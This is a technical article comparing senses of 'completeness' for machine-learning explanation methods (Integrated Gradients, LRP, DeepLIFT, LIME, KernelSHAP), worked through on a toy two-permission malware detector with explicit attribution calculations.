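# Completeness guarantees of white-box and surrogate explanations of machine learning models

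## Four meanings of a complete explanation

An explanation method takes a machine learning model and one of its predictions and returns an account of why the model made that prediction. Developers use these methods to find faults in models, and security analysts use them to check the output of malware detectors. Researchers usually test a method on a sample of inputs, but a completeness guarantee is meant to cover untested inputs as well. However, researchers use "completeness" for several different properties, and a method can have one of them and lack another.

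The need for a guarantee is easiest to see in computer security, where an opponent chooses the inputs. If an explanation method fails on one app in a thousand, an analyst who receives apps at random will seldom notice, but an attacker who can work out which apps cause the failure can submit only those. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) warns that an attacker may feed a system odd inputs that mislead, corrupt or slow down the computation of explanations. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (Geller, 2025) reported that Google had found at least five malware families that use AI to reinvent themselves and hide from defenders. This finding is about evading detectors and bears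 only indirectly on defeating explanations, but it shows why good performance on typical inputs is a poor basis for trust in this field.

### Models, attributions and access

A model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of feature values x1 to xn, and returns an output f(x), the prediction. The prediction may be a class, such as "malicious", or a numerical score. In a neural network, f is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Training sets the constants in that chain, called parameters. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly.

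Many methods return an attribution, a list of numbers giving each feature's contribution to the prediction. These contributions are measured relative to a reference point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with a situation in which the cause is absent. The paper models that absence with a baseline, a reference input x′, which for pictures might be an entirely black image. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls this input a reference and advises choosing it by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, the paper uses all zeros, the background of the images. For DNA sequences, it reports sensible results with the expected background frequencies of the four letters.

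Methods also differ in what they need from the model. A white-box method uses the model's parameters, activations or gradients. A black-box method only sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. It usually sends perturbations, which are altered copies of the input, and fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs. LIME and SHAP, two widely used black-box methods, work this way. The two terms can also describe models. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) uses "white-box" for models that are easy to explain, such as logistic regression. A white-box explanation method can also work on a neural network that people cannot interpret directly.

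A detector's developer has its parameters and can use white-box methods, but a customer of a remote prediction service or an outside auditor of a proprietary system may be limited to black-box methods. If access to the internals does provide a stronger guarantee, a company that withholds its parameters also prevents outsiders from obtaining that guarantee. Arreche and Abdallah regard white-box methods as more reliable because these methods use the model itself rather than an approximation of it. That is a reasonable presumption, but it can't be evaluated without specifying which guarantee is meant.

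### A small detector

A toy malware detector will serve to compare the possibilities. It reads ten features of an app, each equal to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and computes the score

F(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks. It returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. When x1 + x2 is below 1, ReLU returns 1 − x1 − x2 and the score is x1 + x2. When x1 + x2 is 1 or more, ReLU returns 0 and the score is 1. The detector flags the app if the score is 1 and lets it through if the score is 0.

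The features x1 and x2 are suspicious. They can represent the permissions to send text messages and to read the phone's state, respectively. Warnecke and colleagues found that a real Android detector had learned both permissions as signs of malware. The other eight features, x3 to x10, have no influence on F.

Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-variable version of this function, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), and Shrikumar and colleagues draw the two-variable version. Both groups chose it because it saturates. One suspicious feature raises the score to 1, so adding the second changes nothing, and when both are present, removing either one leaves the score at 1. The formula also accepts fractions, so x1 = x2 = 0.25 gives a score of 0.5. An app either has a permission or doesn't, but gradient-based methods need a function that is also defined between 0 and 1.

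Two inputs need explaining. The "flagged" app has x1 = x2 = 1 and a score of 1, and the "clean" app has x1 = x2 = 0 and a score of 0. The other eight features are 1 in both apps. The baseline is all zeros, and its score is 0.

### Four properties under one name

Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method complete if it "can generate non-degenerated explanations for all possible input vectors". A degenerate explanation is one that carries no information. This kind of completeness can be called coverage completeness. In their example, a gradient-based method attributed the classification of a benign Android app to its touchscreen feature, launcher category and internet permission, whereas SHAP returned zero for every feature. Arreche and Abdallah apply the idea to network traffic, where explanations must cover what they call corner instances. They add that an incomplete method makes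 it easier for hackers to fool the system.

A single failing input is enough to refute coverage completeness, but the property does not require explanations to be correct. If only a list of zeros counts as degenerate, a program that returned ten random non-zero numbers for every app would satisfy it.

Sundararajan and colleagues use the bare word "completeness" for a rule of accounting. The attributions a1 to an must add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline:

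a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′).

This is additive completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues also require, under the name "summation-to-delta". For the flagged app, the ten attributions must sum to 1 − 0 = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues present the rule as a sanity check that an attribution is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it is most useful where people use the score as a number, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums from credit data. Even if a method is proven to satisfy the equation at every input, each instance of the equation concerns one input and one baseline, and cannot be used to predict anything about another app.

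Logic-based explanation does make such predictions. Its practitioners write the model down as a set of formulas and prove statements about it, which requires access to the internals. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give the central definition. Take an input x and a set S of its features. The set explains the prediction if the following holds for every z in the entire feature space:

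if z agrees with x on every feature in S, then f(z) = f(x).

For numerical outputs, they allow the two values to differ by up to a chosen tolerance. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) adds the usual requirement of minimality, which means that removing any feature from S would break the guarantee. Such a set is a sufficient reason for the prediction, and its claim has universal validity, meaning that it is true of every input to which it applies.

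*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) shows why "no exceptions" matters, using a small model trained to sort animals into seven classes. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile. Anchor, a method that searches for if-then rules near the input, explained this prediction with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The logic-based explanation needs two more conditions than Anchor's (its six are no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail), but the model predicts "reptile" for every possible combination of the remaining features.

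Weaker versions exist. *FAME* (2026) restricts the guarantee to a region around the explained input, so a counterexample outside that region does not violate it. A catalogue of explanation criteria from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, links "completeness" to a property that comes in degrees. One measure it lists is, among inputs that share an explanation, the fraction that also share the prediction. The toad would lower the score of Anchor's reptile rule on this measure. Universal validity requires the fraction to be one over all possible inputs, including those nobody has collected.

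The remaining sense, descriptive completeness, is the degree to which an explanation describes the whole model. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a study of how listeners understood a music recommender, borrows the terms "sound" and "complete" from formal logic. A deductive system is sound if every statement it can produce is true, and complete if it can produce every true statement. Similarly, an explanation is sound to the extent that each of its parts is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). It becomes less sound if it replaces the real algorithm with a simpler one, and less complete if it mentions only some of the reasons for a recommendation.

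*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) defines completeness more practically: an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. This definition includes accuracy, which Kulesza and colleagues (2013) treat separately. A simple but false account of the whole system could therefore rate high on completeness under the 2013 definition but would rate low under the 2018 one, because anyone who relied on it would anticipate the wrong behaviour.

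Perfect descriptive completeness is always possible for a neural network, as Gilpin and colleagues point out, because one can print every parameter and operation. But the printout would be almost useless to a reader. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs some ten billion operations to classify one picture. Bharati, Mondal and Podder (2023), in *A Review on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, apply a similar standard when they count an explanation that takes the form of a model as complete because it contains enough information to compute the output for a given input. The toy detector is a rare case in which an explanation can be both complete and readable. Its one-line formula describes all of its behavior, including the fact that eight of its ten features never matter.

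An explanation can be universally valid without being descriptively complete. The two properties are easy to confuse because both concern inputs beyond the one being explained. The six-condition rule for reptiles has no exceptions, but it does not describe how the model recognises birds or fish, or how it treats animals that fail any of the six conditions. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the rule is perfectly sound but very incomplete.

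| Sense | What it promises | To which inputs it applies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage completeness | The method returns an explanation that is not degenerate | Every possible input | Warnecke and colleagues |
| Additive completeness | The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′) | One input and one baseline at a time | Sundararajan and colleagues |
| Universal validity | What the explanation asserts has no exceptions | Every input that meets the explanation's conditions (in *FAME*, only those in a region around x) | Létoffé and colleagues |
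| Descriptive completeness | The explanation accounts for a larger or smaller share of the model's behaviour | As many as the explanation lets a reader anticipate | Kulesza and colleagues; Gilpin and colleagues |

### Additive against coverage completeness

On the clean app, a method can satisfy additive completeness but fail coverage completeness. The app and the baseline both score 0, so additive completeness requires the ten attributions to sum to 0, which ten zeros do. But a list of all zeros is the standard example of a degenerate explanation, so a method that returns it here lacks coverage completeness, whatever it returns for other apps.

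Attributions can sum to zero without all being zero. A method could give 0.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2, and so have both additive and coverage completeness at this input. Two further axioms in Sundararajan and colleagues rule that out. Sensitivity(b) gives zero to any feature on which the function does not depend, so x3 to x10 get zero. Symmetry gives two features equal attributions if swapping them leaves the function unchanged and they have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline. Swapping x1 and x2 leaves F unchanged, and both are 0 in the clean app and in the baseline, so their attributions are equal. Since these also sum to zero, both are zero. Every method that satisfies additive completeness and these two axioms therefore gives every feature zero for the clean app, and cannot have coverage completeness while the baseline is all zeros.

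Warnecke and colleagues say that several white-box methods are complete by definition because they calculate their explanations directly from the network's weights. Arreche and Abdallah call the completeness of white-box methods inherent, and infer that a wrong explanation from such a method would indicate a problem in the model. Access to the weights does ensure that the calculation finishes and produces a list of numbers, but those numbers can all be zero even when nothing is wrong with the model, as in the toy detector.

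The zeros correctly show that nothing in the clean app moves its score away from the baseline's. But an analyst cannot learn from them why the detector let the app through. It did so because both suspicious features are absent, and a comparison with a baseline that also lacks them cannot show this. Ten zeros from a correct calculation also look exactly like ten zeros from a failed one, such as SHAP's on the benign Android app, where the random perturbations could fail to change the verdict and leave the surrogate with nothing to fit.

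Changing the baseline moves the clash to other apps. If the baseline has x1 = x2 = 1, the attributions for the clean app must sum to −1, so they cannot all be zero. But the flagged app now has the same score as the baseline, so its attributions sum to 0 and can all be zero. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, which for a malware detector means that the apps it lets through are the ones that can get empty explanations. A baseline in the middle, with x1 = x2 = 0.25 and a score of 0.5, would avoid empty explanations for this detector, because the attributions would sum to 0.5 for every flagged app and to −0.5 for every clean one. The analyst would then have to interpret a comparison with an app that could not exist. Shrikumar and colleagues used a baseline of this sort for DNA, consisting of background frequencies.

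## Attributions computed from the model's internals

Comparisons of white-box methods often include plain gradients, Integrated Gradients (IG), layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. Each runs the network forwards on the input, works backwards from the output to the features, and returns one number per feature. They propagate different quantities backwards, and the quantity determines which kinds of completeness each method has.

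The methods need the toy detector in the form of a network. One hidden neuron is enough:

z = 1 − x1 − x2

h = ReLU(z)

F = 1 − h

The weights, which are the numbers that multiply the inputs, are −1 for x1 and x2, 0 for x3 to x10, and −1 for h in the last line. The two constant 1s are biases, parameters that no input multiplies. For the flagged app, z = −1, h = 0 and F = 1. For both the clean app and the all-zeros baseline, z = 1, h = 1 and F = 0.

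### Plain gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient at the input, ai = ∂F/∂xi, which uses no baseline. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds all ten values in one backward pass by multiplying the slopes between the output and each feature. It uses the weights and the slope of each ReLU, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative.

On the clean app, the slopes between F and x1 are −1, 1 and −1, so the gradient, which is their product, is 1. The gradient is also 1 for x2 and 0 for the other eight features, whose weights are 0. From these gradients, the analyst can see that granting either permission would raise the score. But the attributions sum to 2, and additive completeness requires them to sum to 0.

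On the flagged app, z is negative, so the ReLU's slope is 0 and so is every product that contains it. The method returns ten zeros for an app that the detector classified as malicious. This happens because of saturation, where the gradient reflects only the part of the score that has levelled off. Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-Like Explanation Under a Black-Box Setting*, show a milder form with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function of one variable. The output depends on that variable alone, yet the variable's attribution shrinks towards zero as its value grows. Plain gradients therefore have neither additive nor coverage completeness.

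A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the variant is additively complete only for linear models. In the toy detector, it gives zeros for both apps because the flagged app has zero gradients and the clean app has zero values for x1 and x2.

### Integrated Gradients

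IG gets around saturation by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input. It follows the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the input), and attributes to feature i

ai = (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels.

For the flagged app, x1 and x2 both equal α on the line, so x1 + x2 = 2α. The gradient for each is 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5. Both features differ from the baseline by 1, so each gets 0.5. The other eight also differ by 1, but their gradient is always 0, so they get 0. The attributions sum to 1, as additive completeness requires. In the clean app, x1 and x2 do not differ from the baseline, so they get 0, and the other eight also get 0 because their gradient is still 0.

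The proof that the sum is always right takes three steps. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at each point of the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the slope of g combines the slopes for all the features:

g′(α) = Σi (xi − xi′) · ∂F/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a slope recovers the total change:

∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′).

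Finally, the integral of a finite sum is the sum of the integrals. Integrating the right-hand side of the first equation term by term gives a1 + … + an, so

a1 + a2 + … + an = F(x) − F(x′).

The argument does not require the line to be straight. Any smooth path from x′ to x gives the same total, but different paths may divide it differently among the features.

### Conditions on the proof

Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be differentiable almost everywhere, by which they mean that F is continuous and its partial derivatives jump only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet this condition. The toy detector has a kink where x1 + x2 = 1. The flagged app's line crosses the kink only at α = 0.5, and a single point does not affect the integral.

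IG's completeness guarantee requires the explained output to be continuous. Suppose an analyst explains the detector's verdict (1 for "flag", 0 for "let through") instead of its score. Along the same line, the verdict jumps from 0 to 1 at α = 0.5 and is constant everywhere else. The gradient is zero wherever it exists, so IG returns ten zeros even though the verdict changed by 1.

A function can also be differentiable almost everywhere and yet nowhere on the line that IG uses, because a line has no volume in a space of ten features. For example, a stricter detector that requires both permissions computes min(x1, x2), which can be written as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). For the flagged app, x1 − x2 is 0 along the entire line, so the ReLU is always at its kink. Common software gives ReLU a slope of 0 there, and IG then attributes 1 to x1 and 0 to x2. If the developer had written the same function as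 x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1), the two attributions would be reversed. They sum to 1 in both cases, because x1 − x2 does not change along the line and the slope assigned to the kink cancels out of the total. But the division between two features with identical roles depends on how the developer happened to write the formula. Such lines are common when features are either 0 or 1, since all the features that are present move from 0 to 1 together.

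### The error from a finite number of steps

Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line:

ai ≈ (xi − xi′) · (1/m) · Σk ∂F/∂xi (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k running from 1 to m.

With 20 steps on the flagged app, the gradient is 1 at the first nine points and 0 at the other eleven, including the tenth, which lands on the kink. Each permission gets 9/20 = 0.45, so the sum is 0.9 instead of 1. The sum rises to 0.969 with 64 steps and 0.993 with 300. For any even number of steps m, it falls short by 2/m. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the sum within 5 per cent of its exact value, but 20 are too few even for this tiny network.

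If the gradient changes smoothly, a general bound is available. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives it in the form

error ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖² / (2m),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the length of the line and L limits how fast the gradient can change along it. In an app with all ten features present, the squared length is 10, so with L = 1 it takes 500 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.01. The toy detector's gradient jumps, so no finite L exists for it and this bound does not apply. In larger models L may exist, but the analyst seldom knows it.

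The usual safeguard is to compare the sum of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′) and add steps if the two differ. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the numerical error in the integral of g′. But errors in individual attributions can cancel in the sum. For min(1, 2x1) − min(1, 2x2) at x1 = x2 = 1, with a baseline of zeros, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. A single step, taken at the input where both terms are flat, gives 0 for both attributions, which still add up to the correct total of 0.

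A more thorough check also tracks how the individual attributions change as the number of steps grows. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) did this for a related method that divides an image classifier's output change among 16,384 routes through the network. Across 1,012 images, the error in the sum was below 1 per cent of the output change even at the smallest number of steps. The lists of the most important routes needed more steps to stabilise. For the vast majority of images, the lists at 64 steps shared over 90 per cent of their routes with the lists at 512 steps.

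The number of steps varies widely. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 for three of their security systems and 256 for the fourth, which reads source code. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which they explained by its strong nonlinearity. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, compared its input with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, or 73,216 gradient evaluations in total. Variants of IG can add further errors to the sum. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), for example, follows a curved path and must also approximate the path's direction numerically.

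### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP treats the network's score as relevance and passes it back layer by layer to the features. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) define the method by a conservation rule, which requires the relevances in every layer to add up to the score, f(x). They present this rule as a constraint that many algorithms could satisfy. The rule does not include the network's score at the baseline, f(x′), so conservation is equivalent to additive completeness only if f(x′) = 0, as in the toy detector.

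The version that Warnecke and colleagues tested uses the epsilon rule. Let neuron j receive zij = xi · wij from each unit i in the layer below, where wij is the weight, and let zj be the total of these contributions plus the bias bj. If neuron j has relevance Rj, the share it passes to unit i is

Ri←j = zij / (zj + ε) · Rj if zj ≥ 0,

with −ε in place of +ε if zj is negative. Each unit adds up the shares it receives and repeats the procedure. The small positive number ε, which Warnecke and colleagues set to 0.001, keeps the denominator away from zero. LRP thus reads the weights, biases and activations, and needs only one backward pass.

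The shares do not always add up to Rj. The bias is part of the denominator but passes nothing on, so its portion never reaches the features. Bach and colleagues give the total that does get through as

Rj · (1 − (bj + ε)/(zj + ε)), again for zj ≥ 0.

In the flagged app, the output is the sum of −h, which is 0, and the bias, which is 1, so its relevance is 1. The formula gives 1 − (1 + ε)/(1 + ε) = 0, so the hidden neuron and the ten features all receive zero relevance. The output bias absorbs all the relevance except a small amount lost to ε. In the clean app, the score is 0, so there is no relevance to distribute and the features again receive zeros. Without ε, the rule would fail on this app because zj is 0 at the output and the formula would divide by it.

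If an app has at least one of the two suspicious permissions, h is 0 and the epsilon rule assigns the entire score to the bias. If the app has neither, the score is 0. The rule therefore returns ten zeros for each of the 1,024 possible apps, and its attributions don't add up to the required sum for any app that the detector flags.

Arreche and Abdallah say LRP's rules guarantee that the sum is conserved, and Sarpong and Commey list the method as complete for the same reason. This is correct for ReLU networks without biases, apart from the relevance lost to ε. Such a network has f(0) = 0, so its score equals the difference between that score and its score on an all-zeros baseline. But it cannot saturate as the toy detector does, because doubling every input doubles the output. The detector needs biases to level off, and those biases absorb the relevance.

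Shrikumar and colleagues report that, apart from adjustments for numerical stability, LRP's original rules are equivalent to gradient × input up to a scaling factor. LRP therefore shares the saturation problem of gradient × input.

Bach and colleagues allow the biases' portion to be redistributed to the inputs, which restores conservation. This portion can be divided in more than one way. In the flagged app, the output's portion of 1 goes back to the only hidden neuron, which passes 1 to x1, 1 to x2 and −1 to its bias. Sharing this −1 equally among the ten features gives 0.9 to each permission and −0.1 to each of the other eight. The sum is 1, as conservation requires, but eight features that the detector does not use now count as evidence against malware. Dividing the −1 in proportion to each feature's contribution gives 0.5 to each permission and zero to the other features.

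### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT also makes a single backward pass, but it works with differences from the baseline. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much each neuron's activation changes. It then assigns each connection a multiplier, which is the first neuron's contribution to the change in the second, divided by the change in the first. DeepLIFT multiplies the multipliers along each path through the network and sums the products over all paths, as backpropagation does with derivatives.

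Shrikumar and colleagues use two rules for the multipliers. For a weighted sum, y = b + Σ wi · xi, the change is Δy = Σ wi · Δxi, so the multiplier of xi is its weight. The bias is the same in both runs and cancels, whereas in LRP it receives part of the relevance. For a function of one variable, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δh/Δz, the average slope between the baseline and the input. Each rule accounts for the whole change in its neuron, so the contributions to the output sum to F(x) − F(x′). This sum is exact after a single pass, while the accuracy of IG's sum depends on the number of steps.

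In the flagged app, z goes from 1 to −1 and h from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, whereas its gradient was 0. The multiplier from x1 to the output is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Since x1 changes by 1, its attribution is also 0.5, as is that of x2. The other eight features have weights of 0, so their attributions are 0. In the clean app, x1 and x2 do not change, so all ten attributions are 0. Δz is also 0 in the clean app, and when Δz is zero or nearly zero, DeepLIFT uses the gradient in place of Δh/Δz to avoid dividing by zero.

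IG and DeepLIFT agree on both apps, but they can disagree on other networks. Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks f and g both return 1 at x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, and both return 0 at the all-zeros baseline. For both networks, IG attributes 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same attributions for f, but 2 and −1 for g. Both pairs sum to 1, so both satisfy additive completeness. Two training runs could therefore produce detectors that behave identically on every app but get different explanations from DeepLIFT.

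DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance here, which means that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues say that both DeepLIFT and LRP lack this property, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the claim. Sarpong and Commey say that the Rescale rule and LRP's standard rules have it, but the example shows that the Rescale rule does not. For LRP, the result depends on how biases are treated. With ε close to zero, the epsilon rule gives 3 and −1 for both networks, but these sum to 2, which is more than the score. Leaving the biases out of the denominators corrects the sum, but the two networks then get different attributions, the same ones that DeepLIFT gives them.

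### Coverage and repeatability

The table shows the results for the toy detector. The last column gives the number of apps, out of 1,024, for which a method returns only zeros.

| Method | Flagged app: x1, x2 | Sum (should be 1) | Clean app: x1, x2 | Sum (should be 0) | Apps with only zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 768 |
| IG | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 256 |
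| LRP, epsilon rule | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 256 |

Plain gradients fail on all 768 apps that the detector flags. Of these, 512 have exactly one suspicious permission and lie on the kink, where software returns a slope of zero. IG and DeepLIFT fail only on the 256 apps that the detector does not flag, because those score the same as the baseline.

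White-box methods are therefore not guaranteed coverage completeness by definition. Gradients, IG and LRP, the three methods that Warnecke and colleagues credit with this property, can all fail on a network with a single hidden neuron. A real detector with thousands of features may seldom produce an all-zero list, but this has to be measured.

If a method has suitable rules for a network, the calculation always finishes, because software assigns a gradient even at points where the function has a kink, LRP adds ε to keep its denominators away from zero, and DeepLIFT can use the gradient when its own denominators are close to zero. Some methods have rules only for particular architectures, and Warnecke and colleagues excluded several white-box methods for this reason.

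These methods also give the same result each time, because they perform a fixed sequence of operations. When Warnecke and colleagues ran gradients, IG and LRP three times on each of four security systems, the most important features were identical in every run. Methods that sample randomly lose this property, even if they use gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of randomly perturbed copies of the input. Cai and Wunder replace the gradients in IG with estimates from random queries, and their version of additive completeness holds only in probability, as the number of queries grows.

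A repeatable answer can still rest on a small part of the model. IG reads gradients only along one line, so two models that agree near that line get the same attributions, however much they differ elsewhere. Suppose someone adds a back door to the toy detector:

G(x) = ReLU(F(x) − 2 · ReLU(x3 − x4 − 0.5)).

If an app has x3 but lacks x4, the inner ReLU returns 0.5, which lowers the score by 1, so the app is not flagged regardless of which permissions it requests. This changes the classification of 192 of the 1,024 possible apps. But x3 and x4 are equal on the line to the flagged app, so the inner ReLU stays at 0 and G has the same gradients as F. IG again returns 0.5, 0.5 and eight zeros. DeepLIFT compares only the two ends of the line and returns the same attributions.

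The back door does show up if the analyst explains an app that uses it. For an app like the flagged one but without x4, IG gives 0.5 to each permission and −1 to x3, and these attributions correctly sum to the score of 0. But x4 still gets 0 because its value matches the baseline, even though its absence is one of the two conditions that trigger the back door.

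## Explanations from a local surrogate

On the flagged app, IG and DeepLIFT miss the back door in G. A surrogate method can find it because the altered copies it sends to the model do not all lie on the line from the baseline to the app.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a procedure that many local surrogate methods share. The analyst generates inputs near the original, gets the model's outputs for them, optionally weights them by closeness to the original, and fits a simple model to the results. LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA report this simple model's coefficients as attributions. Whether the attributions satisfy completeness depends on how each method weights the generated inputs and what it fits to them.

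### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME describes each copy by a list z of zeros and ones, where zi is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if it does not. The features are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME deletes a patch by greying it out. In the toy detector, deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

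LIME draws copies at random, asks the model for its output f(z) on each, and fits a linear function

g(z) = b + a1·z1 + … + an·zn

by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

The sum runs over the copies. The weight π(z) is larger for copies closer to x, as measured by the distance D, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to allow at most K non-zero coefficients. They pick the K features with lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to exactly zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

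The simplest version deletes each feature with probability one half and weights all copies equally. With enough copies, each coefficient is the average score of the copies that keep the feature minus the average score of those that lack it. For the flagged app, copies that keep x1 always score 1. Copies that lack x1 score 1 only if they keep x2, so they average 0.5. The coefficient of x1 is therefore 0.5. The coefficient of x2 is also 0.5, and the other eight are 0. The average score over all copies is 0.75, so the intercept b is 0.25.

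For the flagged app, this surrogate predicts 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.25, but the detector's score is 1. The two coefficients sum to 1, the difference that additive completeness requires, but only by coincidence. The surrogate is 0.25 too high for both the app and the baseline, so the errors cancel.

Proximity weights remove the coincidence. Suppose each deletion divides a copy's weight by three, which corresponds to σ of about 0.95 with the ordinary Euclidean distance. The fit then behaves as if each permission were missing from a quarter of the copies instead of half. Copies without x1 now have an average score of 0.75, because most of them still have x2, so each permission gets a coefficient of 0.25 and the sum is 0.5. As the neighbourhood narrows further, both coefficients approach zero, because the closest copies lack at most one permission and still score 1. A very local LIME therefore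 has the same saturation problem as plain gradients.

### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their weights from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are features, and v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their values and the rest take their baseline values. With n features, feature i gets

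ai = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The formula is an average over orderings. Start from the baseline, switch the features to their real values one at a time in random order, and credit each feature with the change in output when its turn comes. In any one ordering, the changes add up to f(x) − f(x′), because each step starts where the previous one ended. The averages therefore have the same sum, which proves additive completeness. For the flagged app, whichever permission comes first raises the score from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets 0.5.

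Lundberg and Lee call this property "local accuracy". They prove that Shapley values are the only attributions of this linear form that satisfy it along with two other conditions. The first is that features absent from the input get zero attribution. The second, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution must not fall.

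The exact calculation needs an output for every set of features, 1,024 of them for the toy detector and over a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP instead samples copies and fits the same linear function as LIME, but without a complexity penalty and with the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s)),

where s is the number of features that the copy keeps and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them weighs 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. If s is 0 or n, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must then match the model exactly at the baseline and at the input:

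b = f(x′) and b + a1 + … + an = f(x).

Subtracting one equation from the other gives additive completeness. Software enforces both equations as constraints, so the sum is correct no matter how few copies it samples. LIME's weights are all finite, so its surrogate can differ from the model at both points. The surrogate's intercept can also absorb a change in the model's general output level that Shapley values would have to distribute among the features.

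The table compares the unweighted linear fit with KernelSHAP on copies of the flagged app.

| Permissions in the copy | Detector | Unweighted fit | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

KernelSHAP matches the detector exactly on copies with none or all of the permissions, but it is off by 0.5 on copies with one permission, which is twice the error of the unweighted fit. No linear function can match the detector on all these copies.

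Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that the KernelSHAP library selects features by default, which can set some attributions to exactly zero and make their sum incorrect. With feature selection off, the largest error in the sum over 3,240 explanations was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Patel points out that this precision follows from how the method is constructed, so it is not evidence that the individual attributions are stable.

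*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) compared the attributions from several explanation methods with known answers, using 2,000 generated formulas made of separate terms whose true contributions were known. If several features shared a term, the paper compared their combined attribution with the term's contribution. SHAP came closest to the truth, but every method's errors grew with the number of features and with the number and size of their interactions. LIME failed to explain a substantial portion of the formulas at all.

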